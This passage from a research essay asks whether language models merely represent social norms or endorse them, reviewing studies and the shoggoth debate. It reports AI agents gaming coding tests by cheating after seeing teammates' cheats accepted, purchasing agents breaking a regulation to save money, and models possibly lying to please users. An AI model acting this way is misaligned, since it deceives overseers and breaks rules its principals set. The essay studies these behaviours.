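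The models also lost most of their lead over individuals. On average across societies, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the mean than 82 per cent of respondents, and the other three models beat between 46 and 58 per cent. In some societies, a model beat almost no respondents. The models tended to be too strict, rating scenarios 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable than respondents did.

The models' accuracy varied greatly by behaviour. Across societies, the correlation between GPT-5's estimates and the survey results was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. In all four models, the correlations were higher for scenarios that respondents associated with vulgarity. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss cultural differences in these scenarios more openly. For example, guidebooks warn tourists about kissing in public, but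 hardly anyone writes about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper. This fits the expectation that text contains more evidence of norms when people argue about them, although 15 behaviours are too few to confirm it.

Asking in the local language helped a little, raising the correlations across societies by 0.04 to 0.12 in a test with 16 societies. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the differences between their answers, whether the question was in English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia.

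The models did little better at identifying how norms had changed over time. For 26 of the societies, the researchers had ratings from about twenty years earlier. Always guessing that a scenario had become more acceptable would have been right 56 per cent of the time. Gemini identified the direction of change in 65 per cent of scenarios, and the other three models in 46 to 52 per cent.

Other researchers have found a similar weakness in models' estimates of moral values. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, compared models' estimates for 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped non-Western ones, especially in the Middle East. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models tended to overestimate the moral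 concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of non-Western nations.

The mixture argument implies that a model should adjust its predictions to the standards of whichever group is writing, but these results show that naming a group often isn't enough to produce accurate estimates of its standards. Eriksson and colleagues note that the models may still contain this information but fail to express it as a number on a scale. A model might continue an Algerian family's messages plausibly and still fail to estimate accurately how Algerians on average rate singing at a party.

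### What happens after a breach

Knowing a norm includes knowing how people react when someone breaks it. If a man lets his dog foul the pavement, a stranger who sees it will probably walk on, while the man's sister may tell him off. Shared expectations about who should react, and how, are called second-order norms, or metanorms.

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict how people react to wrong or rude behavior. They took 450 situations from Social Chemistry 101 in which someone does something the dataset describes as wrong or rude, and wrote a male and a female version of each. Each of 871 raters judged three situations, saying how the person responsible and the observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. The observers were family and close friends, more distant contacts such as co-workers, or strangers.

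People expected restraint, especially from those with no close tie to the person. They expected strangers to do nothing 60 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for distant contacts and 22 per cent for family and close friends. They expected a direct confrontation 35 per cent of the time from family and close friends and 8 per cent of the time from strangers.

Rai and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and three smaller open models. All six predicted too many sanctions where people expected inaction, and they agreed less with people as the observers became more distant. They mainly overpredicted gossip and verbal confrontation. For distant contacts, the open models overpredicted gossip by up to 66 per cent. The three leading models and one of the open ones correctly predicted that strangers are more likely to do nothing. When asked what observers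 should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint.

The models also misjudged how observers feel. People thought that family and close friends would often share in the shame or guilt. A mother whose son has insulted a neighbour, for example, may be embarrassed as well as angry. Shame and guilt made up about 19 per cent of people's responses, but only between 4 and 11 per cent of the models' predictions.

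One possible cause is that people write about events that make good stories, so an argument on a train is more likely to be written about than forty passengers ignoring a loud phone call. A model that learned from such stories would predict arguments too often. Post-training could have the same effect if raters reward answers that take a firm stand against bad behaviour. Rai and colleagues did not compare base models with assistants, so their results can't separate these causes.

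The human answers are also an imperfect standard. Some situations had only three raters, whose agreement was moderate, and they judged 22 per cent of the situations not socially inappropriate at all. They were also reporting expectations, which may be wrong. For example, people might expect strangers to stay silent when the strangers would actually speak.

### How much comes from pretraining

All the models in these tests of norm prediction had been through post-training, so their accuracy may not come from predicting text alone.

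Older evidence indicates that a model trained only on text learns something about which actions people approve of. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) examined BERT, an early model that learned by filling in missing words. The researchers used BERT to turn phrases describing actions into lists of numbers, then found the direction in which the lists varied most. That direction largely separated things one should do from things one shouldn't, with "kill people" at the negative extreme. But it gives each action a single score, which can't represent a rule that changes with the situation.

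In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They studied five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's activations over short scenarios about it and subtracted the average for other scenarios, including some in which someone only broke a social convention. They tested the resulting direction in the activations on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

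The directions separated the posts in all 35 combinations of base model and concern, though sometimes only slightly. The posts' vocabulary may account for part of the separation. Post-training increased the separation in some cases, such as for care in one Llama model, and reduced it in others, such as for all five concerns in one Qwen model. In 68 of 70 cases across base and post-trained models, pushing a model's activations along a direction changed its answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the size of the push.

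These results are good evidence that base models already distinguish kinds of moral concern and that post-training adjusts these distinctions instead of creating them. They are weaker evidence about everyday norms, because Yu and colleagues used breaches of convention mainly as a point of comparison. A model could distinguish cruelty from bad manners without having information about which manners are appropriate at a funeral.

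Post-training can also make a model worse at predicting what people do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in games such as bargaining and negotiation. In games with several rounds, where players return favours and retaliate against unfair treatment, the base model predicted people's choices better nearly ten times as often as the post-trained model did. The post-trained models did better in the first round, in one-shot textbook games and in choices between lotteries.

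"Normative" in the study's title refers to the solutions that theory prescribes, so the study does not directly test social norms. It does show that pretraining provides a lot of information about how people treat each other over time, and that post-training can make this information harder to use. The excessive sanctions in Rai and colleagues' study might have a similar cause.

The effect of post-training on how models handle norms also varies by developer. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined cases where a cultural norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. Post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to favor the preference, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to favor the norm.

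A more direct test would give Strimling and colleagues' scenarios to base models and their post-trained versions. A base model may not follow an instruction to estimate an average rating, but researchers could show it a list of rated scenarios and let it continue the list. They could also compare the probability each model assigns to "sorry" after a writer admits to laughing at a funeral and after the same writer admits to laughing at a party. NormBank and Social Chemistry 101 could supply thousands of such pairs. If the probability shifted as much in base models as in their post-trained versions, post-training would not be needed to explain the models' knowledge of these norms.

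### Norm-following as pattern completion

The studies so far treat norms as something people have and models predict. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, propose that people follow norms by prediction too. They model a person as having something like a language model in the brain, which decides what to do by completing a pattern. In effect, it answers three questions:

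1. What sort of situation is this?
2. What sort of person am I?
3. What would someone like me do here?

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple, and that prediction becomes her action. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. She needs no reminder to avoid eating the plate, because that knowledge is already built into the network that makes the predictions.

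The theory treats norms in the same two ways. Explicit norms are rules that people can state, such as laws, and they affect behaviour when someone recalls them. Implicit norms, such as how far apart to stand, become part of the network through long repetition. In a language model, explicit norms correspond to instructions in the prompt, and implicit norms to patterns stored in the parameters.

Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, and a sanction as anything that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a convention of sanctioning encourages it, provided that convention holds among strangers and not just within a family. In their theory, sanctions work as information. When someone frowns at a person talking in a cinema, everyone who notices becomes less likely to predict talking in cinemas, and therefore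 less likely to talk there themselves.

If the theory is right, models learn by the same operation that people use to follow norms, so we would expect them to absorb norms from text. Leibo and colleagues recall a problem from 2016, in which a cleaning robot must throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones. Researchers expected such common-sense constraints to be hard to specify. A system built on a language model already has this information, so one can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

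The theory also makes the errors about reactions more serious. If a norm is a pattern of sanctioning, a model that predicts too much gossip and confrontation is wrong about the norm itself, even if it correctly labels the behaviour as rude. The theory assumes that adults who share a culture and a language have nearly the same network, and that a model trained on enough of that culture's text can stand in for it. The results from 90 societies suggest that one model can't yet stand in for each of those cultures when given only its name.

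The theory's main rivals explain norms by assuming that people maximise some reward or preference. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour but argue that pattern completion explains the same facts with fewer assumptions. This argument is weak support for the theory, because almost any behaviour can be redescribed as completing some pattern. A better test would use a prediction on which the theories differ. One candidate is the claim that repetition changes implicit norms but argument does not. If that is right, people who accept a good argument against a habit should keep the habit until they have practised another.

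In this theory, a person predicts what someone like them would do and does it in a single step. Whether a language model does the same depends on how it answers the second question, about what sort of person is acting. A base model takes its answer from the text, which may be a sermon or a swindler's email. This is one reason why, as *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) points out, knowing norms is different from being inclined to follow them.

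## The difference between representing a norm and endorsing it

To represent a norm, a model needs only usable information about what a group approves or disapproves of. A model endorses the norm if it is disposed to act on it by default, even when doing so has drawbacks and no one has asked it to. Neither definition mentions feelings or consciousness, so researchers can test for representation and endorsement without settling whether a model has an inner life.

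Endorsing a norm includes being willing to follow it against one's own interests. This condition matters because other motives often lead to the same behaviour as the norm. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because a cheated customer would tell the neighbours has not shown that he values honesty. Endorsement also comes in degrees. Most people who endorse honesty would lie to hide a friend from an attacker, and many would lie for less serious reasons.

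### The anthropologist, the trickster and the amoralist

An anthropologist spends two years in a village where it is taboo to say a dead person's name. She learns the taboo well enough to predict who will take offence and to warn newcomers. She follows it out of courtesy while she is there, but at home she refers to her late father by name. In the village she behaves just like a villager, so an observer would have to see her somewhere else to learn that she doesn't hold the taboo herself.

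A con artist advertises a flat that doesn't exist and asks for a deposit. The scam works because most landlords keep their agreements and tenants expect them to. The con artist also needs to know what an honest landlord would do, such as offer a receipt and ask for references, and may have thought about this more carefully than an honest landlord has.

The amoralist is a figure from moral philosophy who judges that lying is wrong but has no inclination to avoid it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is possible. Some hold that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation. R. M. Hare, for example, suggested that a person who lacks the motivation may be using "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong. If so, the amoralist is reporting their own society's norms without endorsing them. If Hare was mistaken, a model might make genuine moral judgements and still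 have no tendency to act on them. In either case, a model that answers "yes" when asked whether stealing is wrong has not shown that it endorses that norm.

### What the prediction loss rewards

Suppose a model's training text includes advertisements for used cars with faulty gearboxes, and nine in ten sellers mention the fault. The norm that sellers should tell buyers about serious faults helps the model predict both honest and dishonest advertisements, because it indicates what a dishonest seller will leave out and why that seller insists the car "drives beautifully". Training therefore favours representing the norm whichever kind of seller is writing.

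Training does not favour endorsing a norm, and may slightly discourage an endorsement that affects the model's predictions. When nothing reveals which kind of seller is writing, the best predictor gives disclosure a probability of 0.9, and its expected loss on that choice is 0.47 bits. A model whose endorsement of honesty raised that probability to 0.99 would have an expected loss of 0.68 bits.

If the best predictor writes advertisements, nine in ten will mention the fault. That rate comes from the proportion of honest sellers in the training text, though it looks like a fairly honest default. If the context includes a boast by the seller about fooling the last buyer, the predictor will usually leave the fault out, whereas a model that endorsed disclosure would still mention it.

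### Four tests

| Test | A model that only represents the norm | A model that endorses the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Default conduct, when the prompt doesn't mention the norm | Follows it about as often as people in similar texts do | Follows it nearly always |
| Conduct at a cost | Gives way when the character it is continuing probably would | Usually accepts the cost |
| Consistency across framings | Changes its conduct when the wording suggests a different speaker or setting | Changes its conduct only when the wording alters what the norm requires |
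| A persona that rejects the norm | Adopts the persona as readily as any other | May write the persona's lines in a story, but won't do what the persona would do |

Default conduct is the weakest test of endorsement, since most people follow most norms and a pure predictor would usually pass. Testing whether a model follows a norm when that requires a sacrifice is more informative, but people who sincerely endorse a norm also give way sometimes, so the useful evidence is how readily the model gives way. A model that was continuing the words of a scrupulous character could pass both of these tests and the framing test. Asking it to adopt an unscrupulous character makes it harder to pass by imitation alone. That test needs real consequences, however, because a novelist who endorses honesty can still write a convincing swindler, but wouldn't send the swindler's email to a real tenant.

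### Speaking for other people

Researchers have often asked models to adopt other people's opinions. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions based on real participants in American surveys, including their politics, race, sex, age and income. GPT-3 then continued each description by answering as that person. The paper calls these simulated respondents a "silicon sample".

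In one experiment, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 list four words to describe supporters of each party. Writing as a strong Republican, it described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. Writing as an extremely liberal Democrat, it described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic. The researchers showed lists by GPT-3 and by real people to 2,873 judges, who thought that a person had written 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's lists and 61.7 per cent of the real ones. They concluded that the model contained many biases, each corresponding to a group of people, and called the accuracy of this correspondence "algorithmic fidelity".

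The researchers used the mixture formula but replaced the model's own weights on different kinds of people, which reflect who writes on the internet. They took descriptions of people from a nationally representative survey instead, so GPT-3 only had to supply what each kind of person would say.

Later results are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Maier and colleagues of 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which simulated customers ranked the products about 90 per cent as reliably as real customers did when surveyed twice. It also cites a test by Wang on the European Social Survey, where adding a country's name to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. More information about an individual also helps. In an experiment described in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*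 (2026), a model read two-hour interviews with people and then predicted their survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers later.

Models are much worse at predicting individuals' answers from a few demographic facts. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on ten questions from an American survey and sixteen from a survey of 63 countries. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the best of several simple statistical methods, such as looking up the most common answer among people with the same characteristics. On the international questions, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best method.

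The models also exaggerated how much identity determines opinion. Americans' politics explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the models' simulated answers. Larger models' answers were at least as stereotyped as those of the smallest model. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company using these simulations to choose which group to target would choose wrongly at least half the time.

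These failures concern how accurately models represent groups, and they don't make the models any more likely to endorse the opinions they attribute to those groups. GPT-3 expressed a strong Republican's view of Democrats or a liberal Democrat's view of Republicans, depending on the description it was given. It could not have held both views by default, and switching between them is what we would expect of a model that only represents opinions.

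A model's conduct can also differ from what it describes for reasons unrelated to endorsement. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a post-trained model correctly described a group whose answers split 70 to 30, but gave the majority answer all 200 times it was asked for one answer drawn from that group. People are also bad at producing random sequences, even when they know the odds.

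### Stated values and choices

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state when asked general questions with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared stated values with choices for ten values, including benevolence, security and power. Ten models and 47 Americans completed a standard questionnaire about their values. They also chose between responses to dilemmas taken from 3,000 Reddit posts, each reflecting a different value. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

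The models' choices matched their questionnaire answers poorly, and people's matched only slightly better. This could mean that the models profess values they don't hold, but their choices also correlated almost perfectly with one another and, on average, with people's choices. One explanation is that some responses were better advice than others. Two language models had written the responses, and the one meant to reflect power may often have been a poor way to handle a family quarrel. In that case, the choices would be weak evidence of anyone's values, and they would match the questionnaire poorly even for someone who always acted on the values they professed.

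Huang and colleagues also assigned values to four of the models. When asked to pick the response that best reflected a given value, the models were right 88.7 per cent of the time on average. They were slightly less accurate when asked to impersonate someone who strongly held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9 points on average and 6.6 points for achievement. The models still adopted the assigned value in the great majority of cases. The small decline, which Huang and colleagues call "role-play resistance", may not be resistance, since a person who prizes achievement doesn't always put it first in a family quarrel.

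The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in answers to general questions (stated preferences) and in choices within scenarios (revealed preferences). When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose one value in every comparison, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the general questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences counted. But when models could give these answers in the scenarios too, many gave them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A low correlation may therefore mean that a model has no settled preference between two values, rather than that it acts against a value it professes.

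Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's stated ranking into its prompt and repeated the scenarios. This didn't reliably make the models' choices match the ranking, and it made the Claude models less consistent. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from 4,941 scenarios in which models wrote dialogue. The dialogue departed from the models' stated values even when the models had first reasoned explicitly about those values. Revising the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning. A model that represented a value without endorsing it could reason about it fluently and then write whatever people usually say in such a conversation.

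### Following a rule that costs money

Choosing between written responses doesn't require a model to give anything up. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve post-trained models a task in which following a rule conflicted with their instructions to save money. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a printer toner supplier. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days. The cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took a week. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation in wording that varied.

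When the prompt stated that the regulation required certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine would be $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash followed the same rule only 34 per cent of the time, Gemma 4 31B 48 per cent and GLM 4.7 Flash 62 per cent. The other nine followed it at least 84 per cent of the time, and five of them always did. When the fine was large and likely, Gemini again followed the rule every time. Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, so small differences mean little.

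Gemini behaved in this test as we would expect of a model that represents the rule and treats breaking it as one drawback to weigh among several. But this behaviour doesn't sharply distinguish Gemini from people. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a well-known study of day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as the price of extra time.

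Across all the wordings and fines, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent. These figures exaggerate how often the models broke the rule. One wording stated that certification was not mandatory and that the company could use any supplier, so a model that chose the cheapest supplier in that case broke no rule. The effect of the small fine is a better test of consistency, because a fine changes the cost of breaking a rule but not what the rule requires.

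Deadlines had the largest effect. When the prompt noted the regulation and the small fine, and an employee said the order was urgent, every model chose a certified supplier at most 9 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws, whatever the user asked, restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash, and three other models still never complied.

The models mentioned the regulation in 96 per cent of the 6,743 cases that the researchers classified as violations, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain these choices. Unlike the trickster, the models often explained openly why they were setting the rule aside.

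### Cheating that teammates got away with

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents would keep to a rule after seeing other agents break it. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. An agent could pass by writing code that produced the wrong answer for that test, but its instructions forbade this and required it to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified.

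Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Its agents cheated in 7 per cent of cases when working alone, and in 94 per cent when they worked in teams and could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone with no example to copy cheated because they were told, in a single sentence, that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

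gpt-5.6-luna did well when judged by its default conduct, since it nearly always followed the rule when it worked alone. But it abandoned the same rule when the only change was evidence of what others had done and what the system had accepted. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

It is less clear whether the agents recognised that they were cheating, and Vaid did not test this directly. They had the information, because every agent's instructions prohibited the method. In another experiment, an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. Even then, 82 per cent of agents cheated if the system had accepted the earlier cheat. Only 20 per cent did if the record carried no label, so the agents could clearly use the warning.

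The agents' written reasoning suggests that many took the acceptance as permission. One wrote that past records "suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid also trained a probe on the activations of a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to detect statements that cheating was allowed. The accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, on a scale where 0 represents an agent working alone and 1 represents an agent with explicit permission. The probe may partly have responded to approving words such as "accepted", and written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour. Most likely, the agents represented the rule but thought the acceptance had relaxed it.

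Some agents may also have failed to notice that the test was wrong. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced the rate of cheating from 86 to 44 per cent in GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent in gpt-5.6-luna. The earlier cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that every correct solution failed. This helps to explain why 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected.

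A new employee who sees colleagues' shortcuts pass inspection may likewise conclude that nobody takes the written rules seriously. Leibo and colleagues theorize that people learn which conventions apply from approval and disapproval. Under that theory, the agents were learning the team's norm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gpt-5.6-luna did not firmly endorse the written rule, but it doesn't show that the model was indifferent to norms.

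Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, followed the rule and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That is the strongest evidence of endorsement in any of these studies, because honest work meant failing the test and the model could see an easy way to pass. But the evidence comes from one kind of task, and Vaid did not give Claude a persona that rejected the rule. The difference between developers also may not be stable. As Vaid notes, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

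### Whether a model can endorse anything

Some philosophers would say these experiments look for something a language model cannot have. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or aims of their own. A library can hold a guide to etiquette and a swindler's memoirs without endorsing either.

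Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and begin by defending it. They argue that new text can still borrow its meaning from people, in response to the objection that models, unlike photocopiers, write new sentences. They imagine a simple program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Barack Obama". The result is new and false, but it is meaningful because its words and structure came from human writing.

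They then raise a problem they find harder to answer. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about the figure. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have borrowed that reference from its training text. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him.

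Whether that explanation is literally true depends on what an intention is. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this view some credence should take the example as evidence that models have such attitudes. In the abstract of the published version, they emphasise that interpretationism allows even very simple creatures to have attitudes, and that they make no claims about consciousness or intelligence.

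Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal representations of the world, since probes can read them and interventions on them change the output. They consider it an open question whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Programming agents can pursue a plan through many steps, which looks like acting on a goal. But users set these goals, most agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and training may produce only shallow tendencies that a different prompt can displace.

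They regard this instability as potentially the most serious obstacle, and suggest two possible replies:

- **Each conversation may involve a different agent**, with its own beliefs and desires. The one that plays chess today has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday.
- **The model may have one stable goal behind its varied behaviour**, such as pleasing the user. When its answers conflict, some of them may simply be lies.

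Vaid's results fit fairly well with the idea that each conversation involves a separate agent. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the conversation, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no earlier cheats. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated. If the idea is right, an agent could endorse a norm even though the underlying model doesn't. But a model whose only stable goal was to please its user would follow norms when that pleased the user, much as the shopkeeper gives correct change to avoid gossip.

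Endorsement, as defined here, requires a stable disposition to act. A system could have one even if Gopnik is right that it has no beliefs or desires, so the definition doesn't depend on settling this debate. Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about stability applies under either view, and experiments can address it.

### Norms for people and norms for machines

Even a model that endorsed human norms might not behave as people want it to, because people may apply different standards to machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate eleven ways one person could divide £10 with another who had no say. Half rated divisions made by a person, and the rest rated the same divisions made by a language model to which the person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most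 common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared standard rather than their own preferences.

Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate. But people rated eight of the eleven divisions less appropriate when the model made them. The equal split was one of these, scoring about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference was greater for selfish divisions than generous ones. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the entire £10 when the model was deciding.

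In a second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, the recipient could reject an offer, leaving both sides with nothing. People didn't think it was less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for the person to reject it. They seem to accept machines enforcing fairness more readily than dividing money.

A model that learned how to share from writing about people might therefore divide the money exactly as a fair person would, and some people might still disapprove. A different division would not avoid this, since none of the eleven was clearly more acceptable from a model than from a person. People may object more to somebody letting a model decide than to how it divides the money.

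## The objection that predicting humans does not make a model humanlike

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agrees that predicting text involves modelling the people who wrote it. But he denies that a system that does this well will come to think like them or want what they want.

### The actress and the drunk

In 2023, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine an outside mind that knows you well enough to predict your mistakes. If this mind were an actress playing you, she would make the same mistakes without being as error-prone as you are. Suppose a pupil adds 27 and 35, forgets to carry the one and writes 52. A teacher who predicts this answer has to understand both addition and the pupil's mistake. Similarly, the network that Joshi and colleagues trained on unreliable arithmetic apparently computed the true answer as well as the false one.

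A fictional dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, applies the argument to drunkenness and kindness. Doomimir, a character with views like Yudkowsky's, points out that predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make the predictor drunk. The predictor has to know everything the drunk people know on top of what it already knows, and being drunk would make predicting harder. Doomimir concludes that predicting nice people is likewise different from being nice.

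The argument is stronger when the actress has many roles. If she only played a drunk, she might be drunk herself, but an ability to switch convincingly between a drunk, a judge and a swindler can't come from the temperament of any one of them. A base model has to predict far more kinds of writer, and whatever it uses to tell them apart need not resemble any of them. People can also know norms without holding them, as the anthropologist knew the village's taboos.

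A predictor almost certainly differs from the characters it predicts. That doesn't mean it has goals of its own, since an actress also differs from her characters and may want only to perform well. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect AIs built with anything like current methods to have a complicated mix of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training. Such an AI might behave well in familiar circumstances but pursue unintended goals in new ones.

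People also disagree about what counts as humanlike. One reply in the discussion *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?* points out that models will obviously be alien in some ways and human in others. If someone sorted minds by similarity, all humans would still fall into one group and all language models into another. That could be true even if the two groups shared most of their concepts.

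### The shoggoth

A popular drawing depicts a language model as a monster behind a friendly mask. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes, traces it to 30 December 2022, when the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted it in reply to a post about people modifying GPT-3 to make it understandable. Course slides by Lambert describe the drawing as two copies of the same creature, one representing GPT-3 and the other GPT-3 after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training based on people's judgements of its answers. The two are identical except that the second holds up a small smiley-face mask on one tentacle. In Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023), an AI executive who has a sticker of the creature on his or her laptop calls it "the most important meme in A.I."

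In H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, written in 1931, an ancient alien species creates shoggoths as servants that can fill any role, and the shoggoths eventually destroy their creators. According to hedonicescalator, in *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, Tetraspace chose the shoggoth simply as a recognisable symbol of something inhuman and incomprehensible. Shoggoths also resemble language models because they are mimics that speak only in their creators' voices, and it is unclear what the words mean to them. They are a poorer symbol of hidden goals, because Lovecraft gives no motive for their revolt, which hedonicescalator compares to a machine malfunctioning.

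In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi describe language models as a familiar kind of monster, related to much older ones such as markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, reflects the decisions of millions of people and may match none of their opinions, but nobody thinks a hidden personality chose it.

The drawing also encourages people to assume that a single creature is behind the mask. *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* compares this to the shell game, in which a swindler has people guess which shell hides a ball, and asks why there couldn't be "masks all the way down". A commenter in *What would a human pretending to be an AI say?* similarly says that GPT-3 is already "a mess of faces" before post-training trims them down and glues some of them together.

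This is a good correction to the drawing, because a base model continues documents in human voices and has no monstrous voice of its own. But something in the network still has to determine which voice the model uses, and the objection depends on what that something is like. Yudkowsky's main argument about it starts from the difficulty of prediction.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

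Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that GPT models are predictors, not imitators. He reasoned that some text is harder to predict than to write, so a model's task is harder than being human, and that it would be surprising if a system trained on this task thought as humans do.

The writer of a web page might multiply the primes 89 and 97 and list the product, 8,633, before the primes themselves. A model reading the page then has to factor 8,633 to predict 89. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy, but the factoring takes far more computation than a model performs before each token. Predicting such a page is much harder than writing it because the product comes first. If the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply them.

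Yudkowsky gives other examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports something the researchers may not have known until they did the experiment. A person can spend an hour writing a rap verse that a model has to predict as it goes along.

Making up a nonsense word like "mongo" takes no particular skill, because any other word would do, but predicting it can be hard. If "mongo" were five random letters, even an ideal predictor would have a loss of 23.5 bits. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has read the speaker's entire social media history and gives "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent, which would reduce the loss to 2.3 bits.

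These examples show that a predictor may need more ability than the writer, but not that training will produce it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't learn to factor large numbers. Critics replied that a network might memorise very difficult passages instead of learning to work them out, and that it can still improve on plenty of easier text.

A model can also outperform people without solving anything so difficult. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, derives five ways this could happen. One is that people give different answers to the same question, so a model that consistently gives the average answer can be more accurate than they are. If a hundred people guess a cow's weight and their errors are independent and typically about 10 kilograms, the average of their guesses will typically be wrong by about one kilogram. The models that estimated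 Americans' ratings of everyday behaviour probably benefited in the same way. However, a model that gave each guess as often as people do would make errors as large as theirs.

### Whether prediction is harder than being human

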